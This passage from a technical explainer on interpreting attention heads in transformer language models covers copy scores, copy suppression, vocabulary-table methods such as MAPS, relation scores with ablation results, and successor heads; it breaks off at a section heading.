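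A stricter test asks how often a token is among the outputs that it raises most. For each token t, sort column t and check whether t itself is in first place, or in the first k places. Allowing k places makes sense because " Ralph" and "Ralph", or "pier" and "Pier", may raise each other almost as much as themselves. This test needs every column of the table, though a program can compute them in batches and keep only the ranks. Elhage and colleagues found that it also pointed towards copying in their models, but they did not regard any of these measures as a fully robust definition. (Sorted columns also reveal relations other than identity between the input and the output.)

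### The copy score

Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the three name movers in GPT-2 small, which attend to the missing name, copy names in general. Their procedure is a version of the top-k test with k = 5, restricted to names:

1. Run the model on sentences from the task and record the residual stream at each name, just after the first feed-forward network.
2. Multiply this vector by the head's W_OV, which simulates a head that gives all its attention to the name.
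3. Apply the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix to get logits.
4. Count how often the name is among the five highest logits.

The proportion over 1,000 samples is the copy score. All three name movers scored above 95%, against less than 20% for an average head.

This is good evidence that the name movers pass on the specific name they attend to. If a head passed on only the property of being a name, it would raise all names about equally, and the right one would rarely reach the top five. The test covers only names, so the name movers might treat other words differently.

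Step 1 uses the residual stream after the first feed-forward network instead of the embedding. GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, and later components seem to get a token's identity mostly from what the first feed-forward network writes. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) tested this by deleting the original embedding from the residual stream right after that network. The model's average loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. A table built directly from GPT-2 small's embedding matrix, W_E, may therefore describe an input that later heads hardly use.

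Wang and colleagues also checked the heads on complete prompts. The more a name mover attended to a name, the further its output pointed in the direction that raises that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This check is useful because the copy score assumes full attention to a single position, while a real head averages over several.

They then removed all three name movers at once, expecting the model to fail. The gap between the logits of the correct and the wrong name shrank by only 5%, because other heads took over. Of the eight most important replacements, four closely resembled name movers even before the removal. Two others attended equally to both names and copied them, one mostly copied the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. Heads that can copy names are fairly common in this model, and they differ mainly in which tokens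 they attend to.

### Where the tests mislead

Eigenvalues can be wrong about individual tokens even when all of them are positive. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "tea" and "coffee", and this table:

| | attend to "tea" | attend to "coffee" |
|---|---|---|
| effect on "tea" | −1 | −2 |
| effect on "coffee" | 3 | 4 |

The eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the ratio of their sum to the sum of their absolute values is 1, as it would be for a head that copies. But attending to "tea" lowers the logit for "tea" and raises the logit for "coffee", and the head promotes "coffee" whichever token it attends to.

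This can happen because the eigenvectors, (1, −1) and (2, −3), point in nearly the same direction. "Tea" on its own is therefore a difference between large multiples of the two, and stretching one more than the other can reverse its sign. In a symmetric matrix the eigenvectors can always be chosen perpendicular, so positive eigenvalues guarantee a positive diagonal, but the table of a real head is generally not symmetric. Elhage and colleagues mention this problem but still regard positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, because they are unlikely to arise by chance and agreed with inspection by hand. In the example, the problem is easy to see on the diagonal.

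A different error arises with heads that pass on gender, number or tense. We can see it with the heads from the "queens" and "kings" example, where the coordinates are the stem "queen", the stem "king", plural, feminine and "plural verb due". We build a vocabulary table by adding the words "are" and "is", whose embeddings are zero in all five coordinates. Suppose the unembedding matrix scores each noun with the same coordinates as its embedding, scores "are" as +1 times the "plural verb due" coordinate, and scores "is" as −1 times that coordinate.

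The head that copies feminine has only one value dimension, so the small matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O is a single number. W_V W_E lists how feminine each word is, in the order queens, queen, kings, king, are, is: (1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). W_U W_O lists how much the head's output raises each word's logit, and has the same six numbers. Their dot product, 2, is the eigenvalue.

For the head that reads plural, W_V W_E is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0) and W_U W_O is (0, 0, 0, 0, 1, −1). Their dot product is 0.

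| Head | Nonzero eigenvalues | Diagonal for queens, queen, kings, king | Effect of attending to "queens" |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies the stems | 2 and 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | raises "queens" and "queen" |
| reads plural, writes "plural verb due" | none | 0, 0, 0, 0 | raises "are", lowers "is" |
| copies feminine | 2 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | raises "queens" and "queen" |

The feminine head has a ratio of 1, the same as the head that copies the stems, although its output doesn't identify the word. The eigenvalues correctly reflect that the head copies a feature, but they don't distinguish this from copying a token. The top-k test does, because in a full vocabulary the head would raise "actress" and "duchess" as much as "queens", so "queens" would rarely be near the top of its own column.

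The plural head scores zero (strictly, its ratio is 0/0). A researcher who looked only for high scores would miss it, even though it does a useful job. The zero also depends on the embedding of "are". If that embedding had a 1 in the plural coordinate, the dot product would be 1 and the head would count as a copier, even if it never attended to "are".

Top-k tests, by contrast, can miss copying that isn't token by token. For example, the concept heads in Llama-2-7B repeat the meaning of a word, and some induction heads repeat earlier text only approximately. All of these tests also start from single tokens, so a vocabulary table cannot show the main function of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small, which read a signal that no embedding contains.

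### Negative copying

Contrary to what Wang and colleagues expected, two heads in GPT-2 small attended to the correct name and lowered its logit. The researchers calculated the copy score for these heads with −W_OV in place of W_OV. The two heads scored 98%, against 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers, and guessed that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

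This kind of head has a mostly negative diagonal in the vocabulary table, so the table's eigenvalues sum to a negative number. A negative score can also have another cause. Elhage and colleagues saw heads that attend mainly to the current token and have large negative eigenvalues in W_OV. They suggest that these heads may erase information from the residual stream to make room for something else.

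McDougall and colleagues studied one of the negative name movers, head 7 in layer 10 (counting both from zero), on ordinary web text. They found that it does much the same thing there, which they call copy suppression. It works in three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for instance, they predict "love".
2. The head detects this prediction in the residual stream at "and" and attends back to "love".
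3. It writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The evidence for the third step is the head's vocabulary table, computed with the output of the first feed-forward network in place of the embedding. For 84.7% of tokens, the diagonal entry is among the ten most negative in its column. On real text, a token that received at least 10% of the head's attention was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases, so the table predicted the head's behaviour fairly well. The exceptions in the table include many function words, such as "of", "that" and "the".

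For the second step, they built a similar table from W_QK. Each query was a token's unembedding vector, which stands for a prediction of that token, and the keys were the tokens in the vocabulary. For 95.7% of tokens, the highest-scoring key was the token itself.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues deleted everything else it does. They kept its contribution only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and replaced the rest with averages. From each remaining contribution they kept only the part that directly lowers the logit of the attended token. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

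share explained = 1 − D_kept / D_removed

D_kept is the average divergence from the original model when only copy suppression remains, and D_removed is the average divergence when the head's whole direct effect on the logits is replaced by its average. The share was 76.9%.

That figure depends on several choices. The share is 82% when measured by the net change in the model's loss, but 45% when measured by the absolute change at each token. Many other heads in the last three layers also score above 50% on parts of the same procedure, so the baseline for comparison is well above zero. McDougall and colleagues also explain the head's attention less completely than its output. When they recomputed the attention using only the directions that stand for predicted tokens, they recovered 25% of the effect. Adding related tokens and fitting two numbers for each vocabulary token raised this to 61%.

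Even the negative copying extends to related forms of the attended token. In 42% of the cases of strong attention on web text, the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed. In nine out of ten of these cases, the most suppressed token was a related form, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". McDougall and colleagues suggest that "semantic copy suppression" might be a better description.

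Copy suppression also explains 39% of the compensation by later heads when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. With no strong prediction of "Mary" in the residual stream, the negative heads have less to suppress, so they lower "Mary" less.

### Copy suppression and facts

Later work has tested whether these heads suppress copying in general or only copying that would lead to a wrong answer. These are hard to tell apart when the text contains a false statement. For example, a prompt might state that the official language of Australia is Indonesian and then begin the same sentence again. A model that copies will answer "Indonesian", and a head that suppresses the copy makes "English" more likely. Ortu and colleagues had used prompts like this and described the heads that favour the true answer as factual recall heads.

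Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated the experiment on GPT-2 small with both negative name movers. They multiplied these heads' attention to the false answer by ten, and the number of true answers in 10,000 prompts rose from 412 to 5,274, which looks like a gain in factual recall.

They then replaced the false statement with the true one, so that copying would give the right answer. When they strengthened the heads, the share of true answers fell below 70%, so the heads suppress whatever the model is about to copy, whether it is true or false. The same happened in the larger Pythia-6.9B, with a different set of heads. When it missed the true answer, it mostly produced words like "the" or "also".

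Much of the gain in the first experiment also came from other copying, because suppressing one copy often let the model copy the true answer from the subject's name instead. The true answer appears inside that name in 62% of the GPT-2 prompts. With the strengthened heads, GPT-2 gave the true answer in 71% of these prompts but in only 23% of the others.

Campregher and colleagues also found that a head's effect depends on the kind of answer, which a single score for the whole vocabulary would hide. In GPT-2, the main heads vary in strength between categories but always push in the same direction. In Pythia-6.9B, head 5 in layer 24 favours the false statement when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language, and its average effect over all prompts is close to zero. The researchers suspect that heads specialise more as models grow, but because the two models also differ in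 architecture, they call for a comparison of several sizes within one family.

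## Reading what a head does to each token in the vocabulary

The copying tests mostly use the diagonal of the vocabulary table W_U W_OV W_E, which shows whether each token raises its own logit. The rest of the table shows what else a head does. Sorting column t gives the tokens that the head promotes most when it attends to t. If "Paris" is near the top of the column for "France" and "Cairo" is near the top of the column for "Egypt", the head probably turns countries into their capitals. The copying tests miss the head that reads plural in the example with the queens and kings, but reading whole columns reveals it.

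Researchers compute the table from the weights alone, without running the model on text, so they can't miss a function just because their chosen texts never trigger it. They still have to decide what to put on either side of W_OV and which columns to read.

### Choosing the inputs and outputs

The simplest input is the embedding matrix W_E, but later heads in GPT-2 small get a token's identity mostly from the output of the first feed-forward network. Researchers therefore often pass each embedding through that network first. Xiao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention*, found that this gave better results in a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, turned the vocabulary table into a general method called MAPS. They also passed embeddings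 through the first feed-forward network in five of their six models, but plain embeddings worked better in the sixth, Llama-3.1 70B. Heads in the first layer always need plain embeddings, because they run before the first feed-forward network.

The choice of input affects what a result means. Suppose the first feed-forward network already writes something about Paris at "France". A head that only passes this on will have "Paris" high in its column, just like a head that does the conversion itself. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) showed in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* that feed-forward networks add a lot of information of this kind. They used prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", where the next word should be "Apple". They multiplied the residual stream at the last token of the subject by the unembedding matrix and looked at the 50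 highest-scoring tokens. In the later layers, close to half of these tokens were uncommon words from Wikipedia passages about the subject. When they used the average of the subject's token embeddings instead, the share was 4.1% in GPT-2 xl and 11.5% in GPT-J. Attention heads in the upper layers then usually extract the right attribute, and their own weights often contain a mapping from subjects to attributes.

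GPT-2 uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so W_U is W_E transposed. Many newer models use two separate matrices. In those models, multiplying a head's output by W_E^T measures how much the output resembles the input vectors of other tokens, which may differ from its effect on the logits. Elhelo and Geva therefore use W_U on the output side, as Elhage and colleagues had suggested.

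The last choice is which columns to read. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2^50,000 possible subsets, so a researcher cannot try them all. One approach is to start from a known relation, such as country to capital, and check the columns it involves. Another is to start from the tokens the head affects most and look for a pattern. MAPS includes both.

### Value vectors need the output matrix first

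The table has to include W_O because the coordinates of a value vector are arbitrary and need not correspond to tokens in the vocabulary.

Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, tested this on GPT-2 medium with 100 factual prompts that the model completes correctly, such as "The capital of Norway is". They took each head's weighted sum of value vectors at the last position and converted it into scores for the whole vocabulary, once after multiplying by W_O and once directly, which required placing the head's 64 numbers in a full-width vector of zeros. They compared the 50 highest-scoring tokens with the 50 highest for the attention layer's output, the whole layer's output and the model's final output.

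Without W_O there was no relationship with any of the three. With W_O, the lists overlapped more in deeper layers, except for a drop in the last few. Katz and Belinkov conclude that the numbers in a value vector work as coefficients that set how much of each column of W_O the head adds to the residual stream.

Grouped-query attention is another reason to include W_O. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (2026) notes that Qwen-2.5-7B has 28 query heads in each layer but only 4 key-value heads. A score computed from the value vectors alone would therefore give only 4 distinct scores per layer, although the 28 heads write different things.

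One of Katz and Belinkov's examples shows two heads extracting different properties. For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", of the two heads with the largest outputs in one attention layer, one promotes Japanese concepts such as "Yamato" and the other promotes words like "cities". The probability of "Tokyo" rises from below 1% at the layer's input to 25% at its output. Since the heads' outputs are added together, a token that scores fairly well with both can overtake each head's top tokens. "Tokyo" can become the top token this way even if neither head encodes which city is Japan's capital.

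### Scoring a head on a known relation

To test for a known relation, Elhelo and Geva collect pairs of words that express it, such as (France, Paris) and (Egypt, Cairo), and keep the pairs in which each word is a single token. The relation score of a head is the share of pairs (s, t) for which t is among the k highest entries in column s:

φ_R = (pairs with t in the top k of column s) / (all pairs)

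For most relations, k is 10. In Llama-3.1, whose vocabulary has about 130,000 tokens instead of about 50,000, k is 25 because more tokens stand for the same concept. For example, the vocabulary has variants of "Please" with different capitals and spaces, as well as the German "Bitte". The test for copying is stricter, with k = 1, or 3 in Llama-3.1. The test for heads that suppress a relation, such as a head that lowers "Paris" when it attends to "France", uses the lowest entries of each column instead of the highest.

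Elhelo and Geva apply the score to 20 relations in GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. The relations cover factual knowledge, grammar, translation and operations on spelling. They count a head as implementing a relation if it scores at least 15%. Pythia has only 32 usable pairs of countries and capitals, so a head meets that threshold with five correct capitals.

| Relation | Example | Pythia 12B heads scoring at least 15% | Highest score of any head |
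|---|---|---|---|
| copying | say → say | 9 | 42% |
| name copying | Walt → Walt | 23 | 65% |
| country to capital | Chile → Santiago | 31 | 97% |
| object to class | tiger → animal | 19 | 74% |
| adjective to comparative | big → bigger | 28 | 95% |
| word to antonym | love → hate | 15 | 60% |
| word to last letter | bend → d | 1 | 16% |
| word to homophone | sea → see | 0 | 7% |

The 15% threshold looks low, so Elhelo and Geva checked it against random matrices whose entries had the same mean and spread as those of the W_OV matrices in each layer. In five models, none of the random matrices reached the threshold for any relation. In GPT-2 xl, 5 out of 1,200 did, compared with 250 of the trained heads.

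This check rules out chance but not loose copying. A head that copies tokens also raises similar tokens, and "bigger" may well be among the ten tokens most similar to "big". Such a head could pass the test for comparatives without doing anything specific to them. Comparing it with a random matrix can't reveal this problem, because a random matrix doesn't copy. A head's score on a relation is therefore more convincing if the head scores low on copying.

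There is fairly good evidence that heads help convert countries to capitals, rather than only passing on a conversion made earlier in the model. The table for Llama-3.1 70B starts from plain embeddings, and its best head still covers 87% of the pairs, so the first feed-forward network can't have done the conversion. This relation also shows that a head can preserve a word's identity without copying the word. Each country leads to a different capital, so you can still tell from the output which country the head attended to.

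### Do the scores match what the heads do on text?

Elhelo and Geva ran the models on short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and recorded each head's output at the last token. They multiplied the output by W_U and checked whether "London" was among the k tokens with the highest logits. They used the share of pairs for which this worked as a second relation score for each head, measured on a running model. They measured the correlation between the two scores across all heads.

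They did this in two ways. In one version, they forced each head to attend only to the word itself. In the other, the head could attend to the whole prompt as usual. For Llama-3.1 8B, the results included these:

| Relation | Attending only to the word | Attending as usual |
|---|---|---|
| name copying | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| word to antonym | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| country to capital | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| object to class | 0.74 | 0.73 |
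| word to last letter | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| work to location (chef → kitchen) | 0.44 | 0.45 |

When a head attends only to the word, its output is W_OV applied to the residual stream at that word, plus a constant. The two scores can differ mainly because the residual stream has picked up other information since the first layer. The high correlations in the first column mean that this information usually leaves the head's effect on the word recognisable. Where the correlations are low, the model may have no strong head for the relation. For example, the best head for work to location in Llama-3.1 8B scores only 10%. Most heads also score near zero on any given relation, so a few strong heads heavily influence these correlations.

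The drop for last letters has a different cause, since it appears only when the head attends as usual. Elhelo and Geva suggest that some heads switch between operations depending on the context. W_OV is fixed, so the switch must come from where the head attends and the content at those positions. The drops are often larger in Pythia and GPT-2 xl. In Pythia 6.9B, for example, the correlation for copying falls from 0.88 to 0.45.

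The vocabulary table has no column for a name made of several tokens. Elhelo and Geva repeated the correlation test with such names on 11 relations in three models. The correlations were about as high as before, or higher, in 53 of 64 comparisons, and fell by at most 0.13 in the others. The scores from single tokens are therefore informative about longer names too.

### What happens without these heads

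A head may promote capitals without the model relying on it. To test this, Elhelo and Geva gave the models prompts that require a particular relation, such as "The capital of France is", and set the outputs of the highest-scoring heads to zero at the last position. For comparison, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads, and they also tested the model without its relation heads on tasks that need other relations. In Pythia 12B, the accuracies were as follows:

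| Relation | Heads removed | Intact model | Without relation heads | Without random heads | Other tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| country to capital | 75 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.89, 0.90 |
| object to class | 75 | 0.78 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.90, 0.87 |
| word to first letter | 150 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.91, 0.74 |
| adjective to comparative | 150 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.92, 0.63 |
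| copying | 150 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.95, 0.88 |

The model completely loses its ability to name capitals and keeps its other abilities. But this result required removing 75 heads, and only 31 heads in Pythia 12B pass the 15% threshold for capitals, so the experiment supports ranking heads by score more than it supports the threshold. For comparatives the damage is less specific, since accuracy on other tasks also falls by almost a third.

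The random comparison has weaknesses too. Zeroing many heads can do damage whatever their function. In Pythia 6.9B, removing 124 random heads halved the accuracy on comparatives. Elhelo and Geva also drew their random heads from the whole model, although relation heads are mostly in the middle and upper layers. *Head Pursuit* (2025), which selects heads for a concept from their outputs instead of their weights, uses a stricter comparison. Its random heads match the selected ones in number and distribution across layers, and exclude any that the method found to be specialised.

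Llama-3.1 often holds up better. The 8B model's accuracy on nouns and pronouns stays at 0.98 without the 35 heads that score high on that relation, and its accuracy on Spanish translations rises slightly, from 0.94 to 0.97. However, its accuracy on capitals falls from 0.89 to 0.22 with only 19 heads removed. A high relation score shows what a head would write, but other components may supply the same answer.

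### How the relations are spread over heads

Many heads serve more than one purpose. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of the heads that implement or suppress at least one relation do so in more than one of the four categories (knowledge, grammar, translation, and spelling or copying operations). The share is 29% in Phi-2, 20% in both Pythia models and 11% in both Llama-3.1 models. Between 20% and 36% of these heads suppress at least one relation.

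Elhelo and Geva suggest that the low figure for Llama-3.1 8B may come from grouped-query attention. They also found that heads in the same group often implement the same relation, or one promotes the tokens that another suppresses. The shared W_V explains part of the similarity, because all heads in a group read the same 128 dimensions. If one head's W_O is roughly the negative of another's, the two will promote and suppress the same tokens. But the design doesn't force the output matrices to be alike, so the similarity in what the heads write must come from training.

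The counts also bear on how common copying is. In GPT-2 xl, 35 heads copy words in general, 71 copy names, and 60 turn countries into capitals. In Llama-3.1 70B, only one head passes the test for general copying and 14 pass the test for names, while 26 pass for capitals and 28 for languages. These counts don't necessarily mean that the larger model copies much less, because a copied token has to be among the top 3, while a capital only has to be among the top 25. The general copying test also uses 450 common words of all kinds, so a head that copies only place names would fail it.

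In GPT-2 small, the method identifies all three name movers and both negative name movers that Wang and colleagues had found. It also finds 21 other heads that copy names, six of which Wang and colleagues had already listed as backups. How often a head promotes a name also depends heavily on its attention. Head 11 in layer 8, one of the 21, has a relation score of 88% for name copying, but it promotes the name in only 23% of cases when the prompt is "This is a document about" followed by a name. When the prompt is a list in which each name appears twice, it promotes the name in 92% of cases.

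### Finding operations that nobody listed

A list of 20 relations will miss most of what heads do. One could look at the largest entries in the whole table, but tokens with long embedding vectors tend to have large entries regardless of the head, and all the largest entries may come from a few tokens. Elhelo and Geva therefore first look for the tokens on which the head has the strongest effect relative to their length. They call this the saliency of a token e:

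σ = ||W_OV e|| / ||e||

where the double bars stand for the length of a vector. Take the head that reads plural and writes "plural verb due". The vector for "queens", (1, 0, 1, 1, 0), has a length of √3, and the head's output has a length of 1, so the saliency is about 0.58. For "kings" it is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and for "king" it is 0. The head writes exactly the same thing for "queens" and "kings", but more of the vector for "queens" is information that the head ignores.

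For each head, Elhelo and Geva take the 30 most salient tokens and the five highest entries in each of their columns. They give this list to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and ask it to describe the pattern or reply that there is none. In Pythia 6.9B it found patterns such as these:

| Head | Attended token → most promoted tokens |
|---|---|
| layer 15, head 3 | Roosevelt → 1943, 1941, 1936; Edison → 1920, 1900, 1908 |
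| layer 16, head 11 | week → months, month; month → year; years → decade |
| layer 22, head 13 | retinal → eye, ocular; caries → dental, dentist |

None of these heads copies the word it attends to. The head in layer 15 promotes nearly the same years for "Roosevelt" and "FDR", so its output passes on something like a historical period and little else about the person.

GPT-4o described a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in GPT-2 xl and Pythia 6.9B. The share was between 60% and 96% in the middle and upper layers, and between 20% and 60% in the early and last layers. Five graduate students checked a random sample of 272 heads. In 80% of cases, they agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, or about 17% of the sample, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students couldn't see, so the share of heads with a visible pattern is probably below half.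 When a pattern was visible, GPT-4o almost always found it, and fewer than 2% of its descriptions were poor.

Elhelo and Geva also counted how many different tokens rank first in at least one column. A perfect copier would have a different token at the top of every column, while a head that maps words to their first letters would need only a few dozen. The count generally falls from the early layers to the later ones, then rises slightly at the end. Later heads therefore tend to map many inputs to the same outputs, as one would expect if they pass on shared properties more often than exact words.

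*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) uses a simpler procedure. It projects every token's unembedding vector onto the dimensions a head works with and lists the tokens with the longest projections. The list shows the head's subject matter, but because it contains single tokens, it doesn't show which input leads to which output.

### One head that classifies and one that copies

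Xiao and colleagues found two heads in the same layer that attend to the same word and do different things with it. They trained a variant of Pythia 6.9B in which heads can share their attention weights, and studied a prompt in which Michelle has a burger, Helen has a papaya and Carol has a cannon. The prompt ends with "Michelle owns a kind of", and the right answer is "food".

Head 11 in layer 16 contributed most to the right answer. Lists of the ten tokens that its W_OV promotes for various inputs show that it turns objects into their class. Head 2 in the same layer tends to copy the word it attends to.

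On its own, the classifying head attends mostly to "cannon", which is the wrong object. The copying head attends to "burger". The sharing mechanism lets the classifying head use attention weights from the copying head and a third head, so that it also attends to "burger" and can write "food". Another part of the mechanism weakens the copying head at "of", where repeating "burger" would be a mistake. This evidence comes from one type of prompt and from reading lists of tokens, but it illustrates that a head's W_OV can produce a useful output with an attention pattern that came from other heads.

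An object-to-class head can work like the head that reads plural if the vectors for "burger" and "papaya" share a direction for food. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) provides some evidence for such shared directions. It describes sparse autoencoders for individual heads, trained on prompts that mention animals but never name their class. It compares the 32 features most active for the class word with the 32 most frequent for members of the class. The two sets shared 22 features for birds, 23 for fish and 15 for mammals.

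### What the table leaves out

The method works least well in early layers. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, the main weakness of all such projections is that they assume a model's intermediate states use the same directions as its output vocabulary. An early head may write a feature that only a later layer uses, and multiplying this feature by W_U gives a list of tokens with no clear meaning. A head whose token list shows no pattern may therefore still have a clear function.

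Some features don't correspond to any token, such as the signal that duplicate token heads write. *Weights Read and Write Features* examines one of these heads, head 0 in layer 3 of GPT-2 small, and finds that a component it writes is active on repeated tokens of any kind. No pair of vocabulary tokens expresses this signal, information about position, or idioms.

Short lists of top tokens can also mislead when the right word is missing from the vocabulary. *From Weights to Concepts* (Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a direction that stands for a red apple. If the only labels are "red" and "apple", the closest match will be one of them, and the combination is lost. The paper analyses heads in CLIP, a model that links images and text, and describes each direction as a weighted sum of several concepts from a large collection of words and phrases. This approach is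 similar to MAPS but applies to image models, and it isn't limited to a vocabulary of single tokens.

The table also omits the bias vectors. They add the same constant wherever a head attends, but they can change which tokens are in the top 10. Elhelo and Geva included the value bias when they computed the heads' actual outputs for the correlation test.

The hardest problem is that a column leaves out context. It describes what a head would write if it gave all its attention to a token that only the first feed-forward network had changed. In real text, the head spreads its attention over positions that earlier layers have changed. Measurements on running text include this context, but their results depend on the text used. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* compares how much heads in Qwen-2.5-7B contribute to biased answers when the model answers directly and when it reasons step by step first.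 The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.29 to 0.49, although this estimate rests on just nine biased answers with reasoning.

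## Heads that turn Monday into Tuesday

GPT-2 small completes "If today is Monday, tomorrow is" with "Tuesday". Gould, Ho and colleagues, in *mechanistically interpreting time in gpt 2 small*, ran this prompt with each of the seven days and examined the output of all 144 heads. Only head 1 in layer 9 favoured the right day over the other six every time. Head 3 in layer 10 copies the day in the prompt. When they converted that head's output alone to probabilities, the copied day got 0.59 on average. The two heads receive very similar residual streams at the day's position, so one most likely writes "Tuesday" and the other "Monday" because their value and output matrices differ.

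The researchers then gave the two heads only the embedding and the output of the first feed-forward network, fixed all their attention on the day, and added up their outputs. This stripped-down model got five of the seven days right, and all seven when they added back the feed-forward network of layer 9.

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for heads of this kind in other models. They call these successor heads because each one turns an item in an ordered sequence into the next.

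### Scoring heads on eight sequences

The test uses eight sequences: numerals, number words ("one", "two"), ordinal words ("first", "second"), days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months, and letters. For every token in them, Gould and colleagues computed the matching column of

W_U W_OV MLP_0(W_E)

where MLP_0 is the first feed-forward network. This is the vocabulary table with that network applied to the embeddings. The successor score of a head is the share of tokens for which the successor comes out on top, and the pass mark is one half. (In MAPS the pass mark is 15%.) Heads that pass appear in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2, in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters.

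Ameisen and Batson (2024), in *Circuits Updates*, repeated the search in an 18-layer model at Anthropic, with Roman numerals among the sequences. Their best head mapped about 80% of the tokens to their successors, and the second best about 60%. They also replaced each head's output with its average while the model continued sequences such as "1 2 3 4". The three heads with the highest scores ranked first, third and fifth by how much this hurt the model's performance, so the search had found heads that the model uses by looking only at the weights.

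Attention patterns are a poorer guide. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) took three models with a billion active parameters each and picked the five heads in each that attended most selectively to the current token at the end of a sequence, as a successor head should. Removing them lowered accuracy by 38 percentage points in Pythia 1B, 81 in OLMo 1B and 2 in OLMoE. Removing five random heads from the same layers lowered it by an average of 21, 58 and 21 points, respectively. The top pick in Pythia 1B attended mostly to the previous token. Xu didn't compute successor scores, so these results aren't evidence against heads found from their weights.

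### A place and a sequence

Gould and colleagues examined head 0 in layer 12 of Pythia-1.4B most closely. They propose that what MLP_0 writes for an ordered token is roughly the sum of two vectors:

x("February") ≈ p_2 + s_month

The vector p_2 stands for second place, and "2", "two" and "second" contain it too. The vector s_month stands for the sequence of months.

A simple calculation illustrates how a head could use this. Suppose W_OV turns p_2 into a vector that adds 1 to the logit of everything in third place, and passes on s_month so that it adds 1 to the logit of every month. If the head attends to "February", it writes the following:

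| Output token | From the place | From the sequence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3, third | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| February, April | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4, fourth | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"March" scores highest because it is the only token that both parts promote. The best head in Ameisen and Batson's model has similar runners-up. When it attends to "1", it promotes "2" most, but also "two", "second" and "February", which are second in other sequences, and "3" and "4", which belong to the same sequence.

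They found further support by comparing all the heads in the model using independent component analysis, which expresses each head's table as a weighted sum of a few shared patterns. One pattern maps a token to its successor but only partly preserves which sequence the token came from, so "1" leads to "2", "two" and "second". A few others instead promote a whole category, such as English number words and numerals, almost regardless of which member the head attends to.

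GPT-2 small has a head that preserves a token's position in a sequence but largely loses which sequence it came from. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) applied a successor test to head 1 in layer 9, which turns days into the next day. The head passed if the next item was among the five highest logits in the whole vocabulary. It scored 87% on the numerals from 1 to 97 and 91% on number words. It failed on months because it didn't promote months. When it attends to "August", the three most promoted tokens are "ighth", "eighth" and "ninth". No other head in the model turns months into the next rank, and this one does so for only 31% of them. Gould, Ho and colleagues had compared the days only with one another, which can't show whether a head promotes some other token more strongly than any day.

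Gould and colleagues tested the split directly by learning linear maps that extract each part, then combining the place of one token with the sequence of another. The place of "second" and the sequence of "January", for example, should make "February". The combined vectors decoded to the right token every time, but passing them through the successor head gave the right successor in only 90% of cases, and for Roman numerals in only 12.5%. A decoder can use any direction that distinguishes the tokens, including directions that the head's W_V sends to zero. The decoding result therefore shows that the representations can be split this way, while the successor result better indicates how far the head depends on the split.

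### Ten features for the last digit

To find out how the place is encoded, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the representations of ordered tokens. Ten of its features correspond to the place modulo 10, which is the last digit of the place. One feature covers "2", "12", "32", "second" and "February", another covers "3", "13", "third" and "March", and so on. On average, 58.5% of the tokens in a class share its feature. The pattern is clear but far from universal, so they checked it in several ways.

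First, they trained a linear classifier (a probe) to predict the last digit from a numeral's representation. Its ten directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.71 with the ten features. Two random directions in Pythia-1.4B's 2,048 dimensions typically have a similarity of around 0.02. The probe also gave the right class for 94 of 102 tokens that aren't numerals, where guessing would get about ten right. Since the probe was trained only on numerals, this is the best evidence that the sequences share a code for place in the sequence. They also found individual neurons that respond with a period of 10.

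Then they edited the representations. If you subtract the feature for 5 from "fifth" and add the feature for 7, the head should promote "eighth". Edits like this worked in 53% to 89% of cases, depending on the type of token, but failed on days and letters.

For days, part of the reason may be that the week has a period of seven. Moving to the next last digit would take Sunday, the seventh day, to an eighth day instead of back to Monday. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) describes circular representations of days and months in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, in which the last item is next to the first. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the representation of a day around this circle in an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's behaviour changed little near each day and rapidly in between, as if the circle were seven separate states.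 A head could learn the successor of each state separately, without any features for the last digit, though none of this explains the failure on letters.

### How a fixed matrix can count

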